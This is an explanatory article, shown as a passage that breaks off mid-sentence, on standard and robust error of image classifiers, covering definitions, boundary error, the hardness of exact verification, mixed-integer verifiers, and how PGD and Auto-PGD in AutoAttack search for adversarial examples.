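# Standard error and robust error of image classifiers, and their estimation with AutoAttack

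## What are standard error and robust error?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A neural network classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and returns the class with the largest logit. The standard error of a classifier is the share of images it classifies wrongly, measured on images that were not used to train it. Some papers call this "clean error" or "natural error".

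Standard error measures a classifier's mistakes on ordinary images only. People can also alter images on purpose, and for many networks a change too faint to see is enough to flip the label. An adversarial example is an altered image that the classifier mislabels and whose alteration stays within a preset limit. Robust error is the share of images for which at least one adversarial example exists.

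A classifier's standard error and robust error can differ greatly. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One classifier, trained without regard to attacks, labelled 96.4% of the test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0% when an attack altered the images slightly. A second, trained to withstand attacks, labelled 89.7% of the unaltered images correctly and 62.5% under the strongest attack they tried. Most papers and leaderboards report accuracies like these (standard accuracy and robust accuracy), and subtracting them from 100% gives the errors. The first classifier has a standard error of 3.6% and a robust error of practically 100%. The second has a standard error of 10.3% and a robust error of at least 37.5%, which is a lower bound because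 an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

Below, "standard error" always means the share of images that a classifier mislabels. In statistics, the term means the typical amount by which an estimate would vary from one sample to the next, and "sampling uncertainty" is a safer name for that quantity. If a classifier mislabels 10% of 10,000 test images, its standard error is 10%, and the sampling uncertainty of that figure is about 0.3 percentage points.

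### What the attacker may change

A classifier receives a CIFAR-10 image as a list of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each of the 32 by 32 pixels. Image files hold these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most code divides them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, which is another list of 3,072 numbers. A norm measures how large such a list is. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the size of the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

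The limit on the norm is ε. With ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm, the attacker may change all 3,072 colour values at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, call this a commonly used setting, and the attacks in the CIFAR-10 figures above had the same limit. The perturbation ball around an image x, written B(x), is the set of all valid images within distance ε of x. An image is valid if its values are between 0 and 255, so a value of 250 can rise by at most 5 steps.

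The limit ε is meaningful only together with the norm it is measured in. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) test some of their classifiers at 8/255 in the maximum norm and others at 128/255 in the Euclidean norm. Although the second number is sixteen times the first, each limit allows some perturbations that the other forbids. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 meets the maximum-norm limit, but its Euclidean length is about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. Changing a single value by 128/255 meets the Euclidean limit but is sixteen times the maximum-norm limit. A robust error in one norm therefore can't be converted into a robust error in the other.

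The threat model consists of the norm, ε, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. A white-box attacker can compute the network's gradients, and a black-box attacker sees only its outputs.

### The two definitions

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier returns on x, and y for the correct label. The 0-1 loss is 1 if f(x) ≠ y and 0 if f(x) = y. Now draw pairs (x, y) at random from the distribution that the images come from. The two errors are

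standard error = E[ 0-1 loss at x ] = P( f(x) ≠ y )

robust error = E[ maximum of the 0-1 loss over all x′ in B(x) ] = P( f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x) )

where E is the average over all such draws and P the probability. The literature has both ways of writing the robust error. Carmon and colleagues write it as a probability. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, write it as the expected value of a maximum. The two agree because the loss takes only the values 0 and 1. If a single point in the ball has the wrong label, the maximum is 1. If every point has the right label, the maximum is 0. There is nothing in between: an image with one adversarial example counts exactly as much as an image with millions, and it makes no difference whether the wrong class wins by a hair or by a mile.

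Nobody has the full distribution of images, so in practice an average over a test set of n labelled images takes the place of the expectation:

standard error on the test set = (number of images that the classifier mislabels) / n

robust error on the test set = (number of images whose ball contains a mislabelled point) / n

The robust error depends only on the classifier, the data, the norm and ε. It doesn't depend on the attack or on what the attacker knows, because the maximum is taken over every point in the ball, whether or not anybody could find it. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) stress in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that, under all definitions of this kind, an adversarial example may exist even if finding it is computationally infeasible. For deep networks the maximum is hard to find, so the "robust accuracy" in a results table is nearly always an estimate that depends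 on the attack.

### The boundary error

The ball around an image contains the image itself, so the maximum loss over the ball is at least the loss at the image. The same inequality holds after averaging, so the robust error is at least the standard error. The two errors are equal at ε = 0, where each ball contains only its image. Increasing ε only adds points to each ball, so the robust error stays the same or increases.

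Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced the training method TRADES, gave the gap between the two a name. To see what is in the gap, go through the images one at a time. If the classifier mislabels the image as it stands, the image adds to both errors. If the classifier is right on the whole ball, the image adds to neither. That leaves the images that the classifier gets right as they stand and wrong somewhere in the ball, and these add to the robust error alone. Their share is the boundary error, and

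robust error = standard error + boundary error.

Boundary error is named after the decision boundary, the surface on which the classifier switches from one label to another. A correctly classified image adds to the boundary error when that surface passes within ε of it. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, the protected classifier has a boundary error of at least 27.2%. The unprotected classifier labels 96.4% of images correctly, and practically all of them count toward its boundary error.

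Training that lowers either standard error or boundary error may raise the other. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which each input is a number between 0 and 1. They divide the interval into strips of width ε and label the strips alternately −1 and +1. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has a standard error of 0%. But every input lies within ε of a strip with the opposite label, so the classifier's boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always returns +1 has a standard error of 50% and a boundary error of 0%, because its output never changes. Its robust error is therefore 50%, half that of the first classifier.

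A classifier's robust error can be close to its standard error. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) studies an attacker who can replace up to k of the d numbers in an input with any values. Each number carries weak, noisy information about the label. The paper's classifier converts each number into a piece of evidence for one label or the other, discards the k largest and k smallest pieces, and adds up the rest. As d grows, if k stays below roughly √d, this classifier's robust error approaches the lowest standard error that any classifier could reach, and its boundary error approaches zero. If k is well above √d, no classifier does better than random guessing under this attack. The amount of accuracy lost in exchange for robustness depends on the data and on the size of the attack.

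### A case that can be worked by hand

For linear classifiers the robust error has an exact formula. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A linear classifier computes the score w·x + b from a list of weights w and a constant b, and returns the sign of the score. The score times the correct label, y(w·x + b), is the margin. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. (A margin of exactly 0 counts as an error, as in Zhang and colleagues.)

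A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), so the attacker wants to make this as negative as possible. How negative it can get depends on the dual norm of w, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as the largest value of |w·δ| over all δ of norm at most 1. An attacker with limit ε can thus lower the margin by at most ε times the dual norm of w. If the attack uses the maximum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. Lecture notes from MIT show that the best attack in this case shifts every coordinate by the full ε, in the direction determined by the sign of its weight. Together, these shifts lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

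Leaving aside the limits of the pixel range, an input counts towards the robust error exactly when

y(w·x + b) ≤ ε × (dual norm of w).

Let w = (2, −1), b = 0 and ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm. The dual norm of w is 2 + 1 = 3, so the threshold is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Suppose a test set has five inputs with the margins in the first column.

| Margin | Lowest margin in the ball | Wrong as it stands? | Wrong somewhere in the ball? |
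|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | no | no |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | no | no |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | no | yes |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | no | yes |
| −0.4 | −0.7 | yes | yes |

The standard error is 1/5, the robust error is 3/5 and the boundary error is 2/5. Suppose the input with margin 0.2 is (0.3, 0.4) with label +1, so that its score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The attacker lowers the first number by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The resulting adversarial example, (0.2, 0.5), has a score of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the predicted label flips.

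The choice of norm also affects which inputs count as robust errors. At ε = 0.08, the threshold is 0.24 in the maximum norm and about 0.18 in the Euclidean norm, so the input with margin 0.2 is a robust error only under the maximum-norm threat model.

The attacker's gain is modest with only two coordinates, but it grows with the number of coordinates, as described in the MIT notes. If an image has 3,072 values and every weight has size 0.01, shifting each value by 8/255 changes the score by about 0.96, although each value contributes only about 0.0003.

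*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example in which this mechanism makes the gap between the two errors as large as possible. The task is to tell whether the line in a small square image is vertical or horizontal. The vertical images are also slightly brighter, because a small amount a is added to each of their pixels and subtracted from each pixel of the horizontal images. A linear classifier that sums the pixels and compares the total with a threshold classifies every image correctly, but it uses only the brightness, which an attacker can cancel by changing each pixel by a. In the maximum norm, its standard error is therefore 0 and its robust error is 100% once ε reaches a. The paper also describes a quadratic classifier for four-pixel images that detects the direction of the line. Its standard error is also 0, but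 an attacker has to alter the line visibly to change its answer.

With more than two classes, the condition has to hold against every incorrect class. An input counts as a robust error if, somewhere in the ball, the logit of an incorrect class is at least as large as the logit of the correct one. If the logits are linear in x, the difference between any two of them is also linear, so we can repeat the same calculation for each incorrect class. We can't do this for a deep network, because its logits are not linear in x.

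### Rival definitions

The definition above assumes that the correct label of x is correct everywhere in the ball. Not everyone defines robust error this way. Diochnos and colleagues sorted the definitions in the literature by what f(x′), the classifier's label for the perturbed point, has to differ from. In the "corrupted instance" definition, which is the one used above, it has to differ from the correct label of x. In the "error region" definition, it has to differ from the correct label of x′. In the "prediction change" definition, it has to differ from f(x), the classifier's label for the original, so correct labels play no role.

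On the toy problem with alternating strips the choice decides everything. The figures follow directly from the definitions:

| The perturbed point counts as an error if its label differs from | Classifier that knows the strips | Classifier that always answers +1 |
|---|---|---|
| the correct label of the original point | 100% | 50% |
| the correct label of the perturbed point | 0% | 100% |
| the classifier's answer on the original point | 100% | 0% |

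Diochnos and colleagues argue for using the correct label of the perturbed point, and the middle row supports them best. Under their definition, a classifier that is right everywhere cannot have adversarial examples, whereas under the other two it can have a very high robust error. They also show that the definitions disagree on less contrived problems, such as learning rules that return "true" when all the bits on a certain list are 1. Suppose the learned rule checks 20 bits and the correct rule only 2. In a random string, about half of the 20 bits are 0, and all of those must become 1 before the learned rule switches to "true". Their formula for prediction change therefore gives an average of about 10 bit flips, which makes the learned rule look robust. But three flips are always enough to produce a mistake. Typically the attacker sets the two bits that the correct rule checks to 1, so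 the correct answer becomes "true" while the learned rule still returns "false".

Measuring robustness by change of prediction also counts misclassified inputs as robust if they lie far from the decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues measure robustness as the average distance to the nearest point at which the decision flips, and they state that this does not depend on the correct labels. In the five-input example, the misclassified input with margin −0.4 lies farther from the boundary than the correctly classified inputs with margins 0.2 and 0.1, so it contributes more to the average than either of them. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) calls the probability that an attack changes the prediction "susceptibility", and reports an experiment in which larger perturbations during training lowered the susceptibility and raised the robust error. Both can happen together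 only if more inputs are misclassified throughout their ball. Susceptibility also differs from the boundary error because it includes inputs that an attack flips from wrong to right. At ε = 0.15 the threshold in the five-input example is 0.45. The robust error is still 3/5, but the susceptibility is now 3/5 as well, and adding the standard error of 1/5 to the susceptibility would count the misclassified input twice.

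Change of prediction is therefore a poor substitute, but choosing between the two kinds of correct label is harder. Pang and colleagues argue against the fixed label by examining how classifiers are trained. The usual adversarial training loss compares the correct label probabilities at x with the classifier's probabilities at the worst x′ in the ball. If the correct probabilities shift gradually from one class to the other as x moves, a classifier that reproduces them exactly does not minimise this loss, because one whose probabilities change less with x has a lower loss. In a one-dimensional demonstration with 60,000 training samples, a small network trained on this loss did not recover the correct probabilities. It came close when the loss instead compared its output at x′ with the correct probabilities at x′. Pang and colleagues suggest that the conflict between robustness and accuracy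 may stem from the definition of robust error.

This is a good objection to a training loss, but it matters much less for the robust error in a results table, and Pang and colleagues do not apply it there. The 0-1 loss depends only on the top label, and they consider it reasonable to assume that the correct top label stays the same within the ball. If it does, the perturbed point's label matches the fixed label, so the two definitions give the same number. They therefore keep the usual criterion and test their own classifiers with AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020.

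The assumption can fail, and in the strips example it fails everywhere. It is plausible for photographs at 8/255, since moving each colour value by 8 steps out of 255 will rarely turn a cat into a dog, though experiments are needed to establish what people see in attacked images. Keeping the fixed label is also practical, because scoring a classifier against the correct label of x′ requires a correct label for every point in every ball, and a test set has only one label per image. Diochnos and colleagues accept that the other definitions may serve as approximations when the correct label of x′ is not available.

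When ε is large enough, no classifier can have a low robust error. In the maximum norm with ε = 1/2, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier assigns this grey image a single label, which is wrong for nine images out of ten if there are ten equally common classes. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 90% in this case. For comparison, an ε of 8/255 is about a sixteenth of 1/2.

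## Why can the robust error rarely be computed exactly?

One adversarial example is enough to show that an image counts towards the robust error. Anyone can check the example by measuring the perturbation and running the classifier once. Showing that an image does not count requires proving that the classifier returns the correct label at every point in the ball. Failed attempts to find an adversarial example do not prove this, however many there are, because the next attempt may succeed.

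### Trying every point

A computer could run the classifier on every point in the ball if there were few enough. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number values (the original and eight steps in either direction). That allows up to 17^3072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. The classifier also accepts fractional values, so the ball as defined above contains infinitely many points.

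Checking only the corners of the ball, where every value has moved up or down by the full ε, does not help much. There are 2^3072 corners, a number with 925 digits, and although a linear classifier's worst point is always a corner, a deep network's can be anywhere in the ball. For example, suppose the input is a single number x, the original is x = 0, ε is 1, and the margin is |x − 0.5| − 0.2, which a network with two hidden neurons can compute. The margin is 0.3 at x = 0, 1.3 at x = −1 and 0.3 at x = 1, so the classifier is right at the original and at both corners. But at x = 0.5 the margin is −0.2 and the classifier is wrong.

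The 0-1 loss is 0 when the classifier's prediction is correct and 1 when it is wrong. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it cannot guide the search for a perturbation that causes an error.

### How hard the problem is in general

Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes an input z and returns max(0, z). Without these units the network would be linear, and we could use the dual-norm formula to determine whether any allowed perturbation of a given image would cause it to be misclassified.

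*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that with ReLUs it becomes NP-complete to decide whether any input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Searching for an adversarial example in the maximum norm is a problem of this kind. The ball sets a lower and an upper limit for each input value, and the output constraint is that the logit of some wrong class is at least as large as the logit of the correct one.

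A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, as a proposed adversarial example can. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. A method is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

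Katz and colleagues start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Each variable becomes an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. A clause whose three parts have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

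y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three parts are 0, y is 0, and if at least one is 1, y is exactly 1. The network then adds up the clause outputs. With n clauses, the sum reaches n only if the chosen values satisfy the whole formula.

Network inputs can also be fractions, and an input of 0.5 is neither true nor false. To exclude such values, the proof adds a term for each input v, which we can write with 0.1 as the small constant:

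g(v) = max(0, 0.1 − v) + max(0, v − 0.9).

This term is 0.1 when v is 0 or 1 and smaller in between. The printed proof mistakenly requires only that g(v) lie between 0 and 0.1, which also allows v = 0.5, where g(v) is 0. Requiring g(v) to equal 0.1 fixes the step, and the theorem still holds.

This construction can be extended to robust error. Suppose a network has k inputs and two classes. The logit of the wrong class is the sum of all the clause outputs and all the terms g(v), and the logit of the correct class is the constant n + 0.1k. The wrong logit never exceeds this constant, and equals it only when every input is 0 or 1 and the formula is satisfied. The network correctly labels the input with 0.5 everywhere, because every g(0.5) is 0 and the wrong logit is therefore at most n there. Since a tie counts as an error, the ball of radius 1/2 around this input in the maximum norm contains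 an error exactly when the formula has a solution. An algorithm that could quickly decide, for every ReLU network, whether an input counts towards the robust error could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The network in this argument has only one hidden layer.

Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied methods that guarantee a radius within which no adversarial example exists. This radius may be smaller than the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true ℓ₁ distance (the sum of the absolute changes) for every ReLU network with n neurons. Here o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows, and ln n is about 9.2 for 10,000 neurons. The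 proof translates the set cover problem (choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element) into a network, and set cover has a known limit of this kind. The theorem covers only the ℓ₁ norm, so it leaves open how well one can approximate the distance in the maximum norm, which most robustness papers use.

Both results concern the worst network that anyone could construct, such as one that encodes a logic puzzle. A method that takes exponential time on such a network may be quick on a trained image classifier. Katz and colleagues make this point about their own verifier, Reluplex. They ran it on networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system, each with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. Since each ReLU can be on or off, Reluplex might have had to consider 2^300 cases, but it never had to fix more than 69 ReLUs at once. The running time also depended heavily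 on the size of the ball. For one input, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 alters the network's answer, and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for changes of up to 0.1.

### Exact verification, step by step

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a ball contains no adversarial example. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) distinguishes two kinds. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves that the ball is free of adversarial examples or finds one. An incomplete verifier may reach neither result, however long it runs. The paper's verifier is complete and works by rewriting the network as linear constraints.

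The verifier begins by bounding the input of each ReLU. For example, suppose a neuron computes z = 10p − 5q from two pixel values, p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, and ε is 0.1. At the original image, z is 0.5. A perturbation can move z by at most 10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 in either direction, so z lies between −1 and 2. If both bounds were positive, the ReLU would return z throughout the ball, and if both were negative, it would return 0. In either case the unit would be linear within the ball, and Tjeng and colleagues call such units stable. This neuron is unstable because z is positive in one part of the ball and negative in another.

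For an unstable ReLU the verifier introduces a binary variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. With input bounds l and u and output y, the constraints are y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a). For our neuron, l = −1 and u = 2:

| Constraint | If a = 0 | If a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 |
| y ≥ z | y ≥ z | y ≥ z |
| y ≤ 2a | y ≤ 0 | y ≤ 2 |
| y ≤ z + 1 − a | y ≤ z + 1 | y ≤ z |

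The constraints in the middle column allow only y = 0 with z between −1 and 0, and those in the right-hand column allow only y = z with z between 0 and 2. Together, the two cases describe the ReLU exactly.

The verifier combines these constraints for every unstable ReLU with the linear equations of the layers, the limits of the ball, and the condition that some wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem for which commercial solvers exist. If the solver finds values that meet all the constraints, the pixel values among them form an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, the image is robust.

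Fifty unstable ReLUs already allow 2^50 settings of the binary variables, more than a thousand trillion, so the solver avoids trying them all. It uses branch and bound, which starts by relaxing the problem: a may now be any number from 0 to 1. The constraint y ≤ 2a then requires a to be at least y/2, and y ≤ z + 1 − a requires it to be at most z + 1 − y. A suitable a exists only if y/2 ≤ z + 1 − y, which simplifies to

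y ≤ (2/3)(z + 1).

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, this line encloses a triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). It contains every pair of z and y that can occur, along with some that cannot, such as z = 0 and y = 2/3. The relaxed problem is quick to solve because it has only linear constraints and no binary variables. If the relaxed problem has no adversarial example, neither does the network.

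Suppose a second neuron in the same layer computes 2z − 2, and the margin of the classifier is

m = 1.2 − y + max(0, 2z − 2).

The true minimum of m is 0.2, at z = 1, so the image is robust. The relaxed problem allows y = 4/3 at z = 1, which gives m = −0.13. This is a false alarm, because the ReLU returns 1 there. The solver then branches by splitting the problem at z = 0. For z ≤ 0, y is 0 and the margin is 1.2. For z ≥ 0, y equals z and the lowest margin is 0.2. Both margins are positive, so the proof is complete after one split, even though the second ReLU was also unstable.

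In harder cases a half remains undecided, and the solver splits it again on another ReLU. With k unstable ReLUs, it may produce 2^k pieces. Reluplex also splits on ReLUs, but *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that Reluplex's key idea is to delay splitting, because the solver never has to split on many of them.

An incomplete verifier can stop at the relaxed bounds. Weng and colleagues replace the triangle with the strip between two parallel lines, which for our neuron are (2/3)z and (2/3)(z + 1). The strip is looser, but linear bounds are easy to propagate from layer to layer, so the method needs no solver. On small networks, the method was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, and its guaranteed radii were a third to a half of the exact distances that Reluplex found.

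### What verifiers can decide

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 units, at ε = 8/255. With a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, the verifier left only 0.31% of the test images undecided. However, the classifier had been trained to make proofs easy, and its standard error was 72.93%, so this result does not show that the verifier would decide as many images for an accurate classifier.

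How a network is trained affects verification time more than its size does. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that had the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. One was trained with a method designed for certificates. On average, 121 of its ReLUs were unstable and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. The other was trained on adversarial examples. It had 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image, and 3% of images were still undecided at the time limit. A third network had ten times as many ReLUs, but only 312 were unstable, and it took 46 seconds.

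Networks that are easy to verify tend not to have the best results. Croce and Hein (2020) wrote in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that defences with proofs could not yet compete with adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 when the perturbations are large.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares them. The verifier α,β-CROWN came first in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and again in 2026, ahead of twelve other tools. It computes linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor, adjusts the slopes of the bounding lines to tighten the bounds, and splits ReLUs when the bounds are still too loose. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programs like those of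 Tjeng and colleagues.

The 2026 benchmarks give an idea of what researchers now consider difficult but feasible. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe two networks for CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. They have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the larger is almost a standard ResNet-18, a common image classifier. A verifier has 100 seconds for each image. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but its benchmark has only 18 problems, some of which allow changes to only one pixel.

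Vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, remain much harder to verify. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, deliberately made the two in the competition shallow and narrow, with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their standard errors are about 40% and 38%, and ε is 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

The competition tests verifiers on selected images, so a verifier's success rate there is not the share of ordinary test images it could decide. For the transformer benchmark, the team removed every image for which a strong attack found an adversarial example and every image that a simple verifier could prove robust. It then drew 100 of the remaining images per network. For CIFAR-100, it removed the images that were easy to prove robust but kept some with adversarial examples, which make up about 18% of the benchmark. These selections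 are useful for ranking verifiers, but the robust error has to be computed over all the test images.

Checking a whole test set can also take a long time. If each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images used its full 100 seconds, a single machine would need more than eleven days, and some images might still be undecided.

### Bounds from both sides

Even an unfinished verification gives useful information. Each image in a test set falls into one of three groups. For some images there is a known mislabelled point in the ball, which may be the original image itself. For others there is a proof that no such point exists. The rest are undecided. Counting the undecided images as robust gives the lowest value that the robust error can have, and counting them as errors gives the highest, which is the certified robust error. On a fixed test set, therefore,

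error found by attack ≤ robust error ≤ certified robust error.

The two bounds can be far apart. For one small MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found mislabelled points for 14.36% of the test images and had proofs for 69.19%. The robust error at ε = 0.1 was therefore somewhere between 14.36% and 30.81%. An older verifier had proofs for 372 of the undecided images, and a proof from any source is good enough. Since the test set has 10,000 images, combining the two sets of proofs lowers the upper bound to 27.09%. Attacks combine in the same way: an image counts as an error if any one of them succeeds, so adding an attack can raise the lower bound but never reduce it. (For some other networks the two bounds nearly meet.)

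When the exact robust error is known, we can measure how much an attack misses. For an MNIST network at ε = 0.4, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each test image could be misclassified under an allowed perturbation, and obtained a robust error of 48.98%. Projected gradient descent, a widely used attack that follows the network's gradients, had found errors for only 39.22% of the images.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, trace such shortfalls to two compromises. First, because the 0-1 loss has no useful slope, an attack maximises a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, and the network may still give the correct label where the substitute is highest. A common substitute is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities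 of 34%, 33% and 33% at one point of the ball, and 45%, 50% and 5% at another, with the correct class first each time. The cross-entropy is higher at the first point, where the label is right, than at the second, where it is wrong. Second, the search may stop before it reaches the highest point of the surrogate loss. Both compromises make the measured error too low, and they cannot make it too high as long as the attack counts an image only after checking that the label has changed.

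The altered image must also lie inside the ball. If a programming mistake lets the attack change a value by 9/255 when ε is 8/255, or raise it above the maximum pixel value, the attack may succeed on images that are robust, and the reported error may exceed the true one. Even tiny violations can matter. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one verifier could then prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. Since 2026, the altered input must satisfy the original limits exactly.

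The upper bound is only as reliable as the verifier, which can have bugs or rounding errors. VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

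## How does AutoAttack use gradients to search for adversarial examples?

AutoAttack runs four attacks on the same test images. Two of them use the network's gradients to increase a surrogate loss. Both are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein developed from projected gradient descent (PGD). The other two, FAB and Square Attack, search in different ways.

### Projected gradient descent

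Kurakin and colleagues (2017) and Madry and colleagues (2018) introduced PGD as an attack on image classifiers. It starts at the original image, or at a random point in the perturbation ball, and repeats three operations, anywhere from ten to a thousand times:

1. Compute the gradient of the surrogate loss with respect to every value in the image. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image.
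2. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, which is up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
3. Return any value that has left the ball to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.

In symbols, with L for the surrogate loss and P for the projection,

next x = P( x + α · sign(gradient of L at x) ).

Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack uses gradient ascent to increase the loss. Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original image, ε is 8 and the step size α is 2. If the value has reached 107, the next upward step takes it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

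Any smooth loss is almost linear over a short distance, so PGD chooses each small step using the best attack on a linear classifier, which depends only on the signs of the weights. It computes a new gradient after each step because the network is not linear over the whole ball. PGD with a single step of size ε is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an earlier and weaker attack. In the Euclidean norm, the step is the gradient rescaled to a fixed length.

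### Why a fixed step can fail

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the original is x = 0, ε is 1 and the margin is |x − 0.5| − 0.2, so the classifier is wrong between 0.3 and 0.7. PGD starts at 0 and uses the negative of the margin as its loss. With α = 1, it jumps to 1, where the gradient points back, and alternates between 0 and 1 forever. With α = 0.01, it has only reached 0.2 after 20 steps. With α = 0.25, it reaches 0.5 in two steps, and the attack succeeds.

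PGD gets caught in such loops on real networks too. Its next point depends only on the current one, so if it returns to a point, it will repeat the same moves. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) shows a run on the CIFAR-10 classifier of Carmon and colleagues that began to alternate between two points after 845 iterations. Doldo, Everett and colleagues stop the attack at the first repeated point, and stopping there can't change the outcome. On five ImageNet classifiers, this saved 42% to 92% of the iterations. On two of their four CIFAR-100 classifiers, it saved less than 2%, because PGD rarely looped within the 1,000 iterations allowed.

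Steps that are too small also weaken attacks outside image classification. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested classifiers for cybersecurity data and found that PGD with steps of 0.01 was weaker than single-step FGSM. PGD grew stronger with larger steps and overtook FGSM at a step size of about 0.05. The paper describes this as specific to normalised tabular data, but the arithmetic applies to any data. Ten steps of 0.01 move a value by at most 0.1, far short of an ε of 0.3.

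Many papers use a step size of ε/4. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, divides 2.5ε by the number of steps, which is ten. This is a sensible default, but no single value suits every classifier. Croce and Hein also object that PGD runs the same way regardless of how many iterations remain and whether the loss is still rising. In their experiments, the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the step size was extremely small, and extremely small steps did not give better results in the end. PGD with a thousand iterations may therefore be hardly stronger than PGD with a hundred.

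### How Auto-PGD sets its steps

The number of iterations is the only parameter the user chooses in APGD, and AutoAttack sets it to 100. The first step size η is 2ε. In the maximum norm, this is the full width of the ball, so a step of this size moves every value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its permitted range, wherever it started.

APGD does not go all the way to that point. It adds momentum, which means that each move keeps part of the previous one:

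z = P( x + η · sign(gradient of L at x) )

next x = P( x + 0.75 · (z − x) + 0.25 · (x − previous x) ).

In the one-dimensional example, the first move goes from 0 to 1 without momentum, because there is no earlier move. The gradient at 1 points left, so z is −1, and the next point is 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. There the gradient points right, so z is 1, and the next point is −0.25 + 0.9375 − 0.3125 = 0.375, which the classifier gets wrong. Without momentum, the attack would bounce between −1 and 1.

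At certain iterations, called checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve the step size. Croce and Hein define the checkpoints as fractions p of the total number of iterations. The first two fractions are p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22, and the rest follow from

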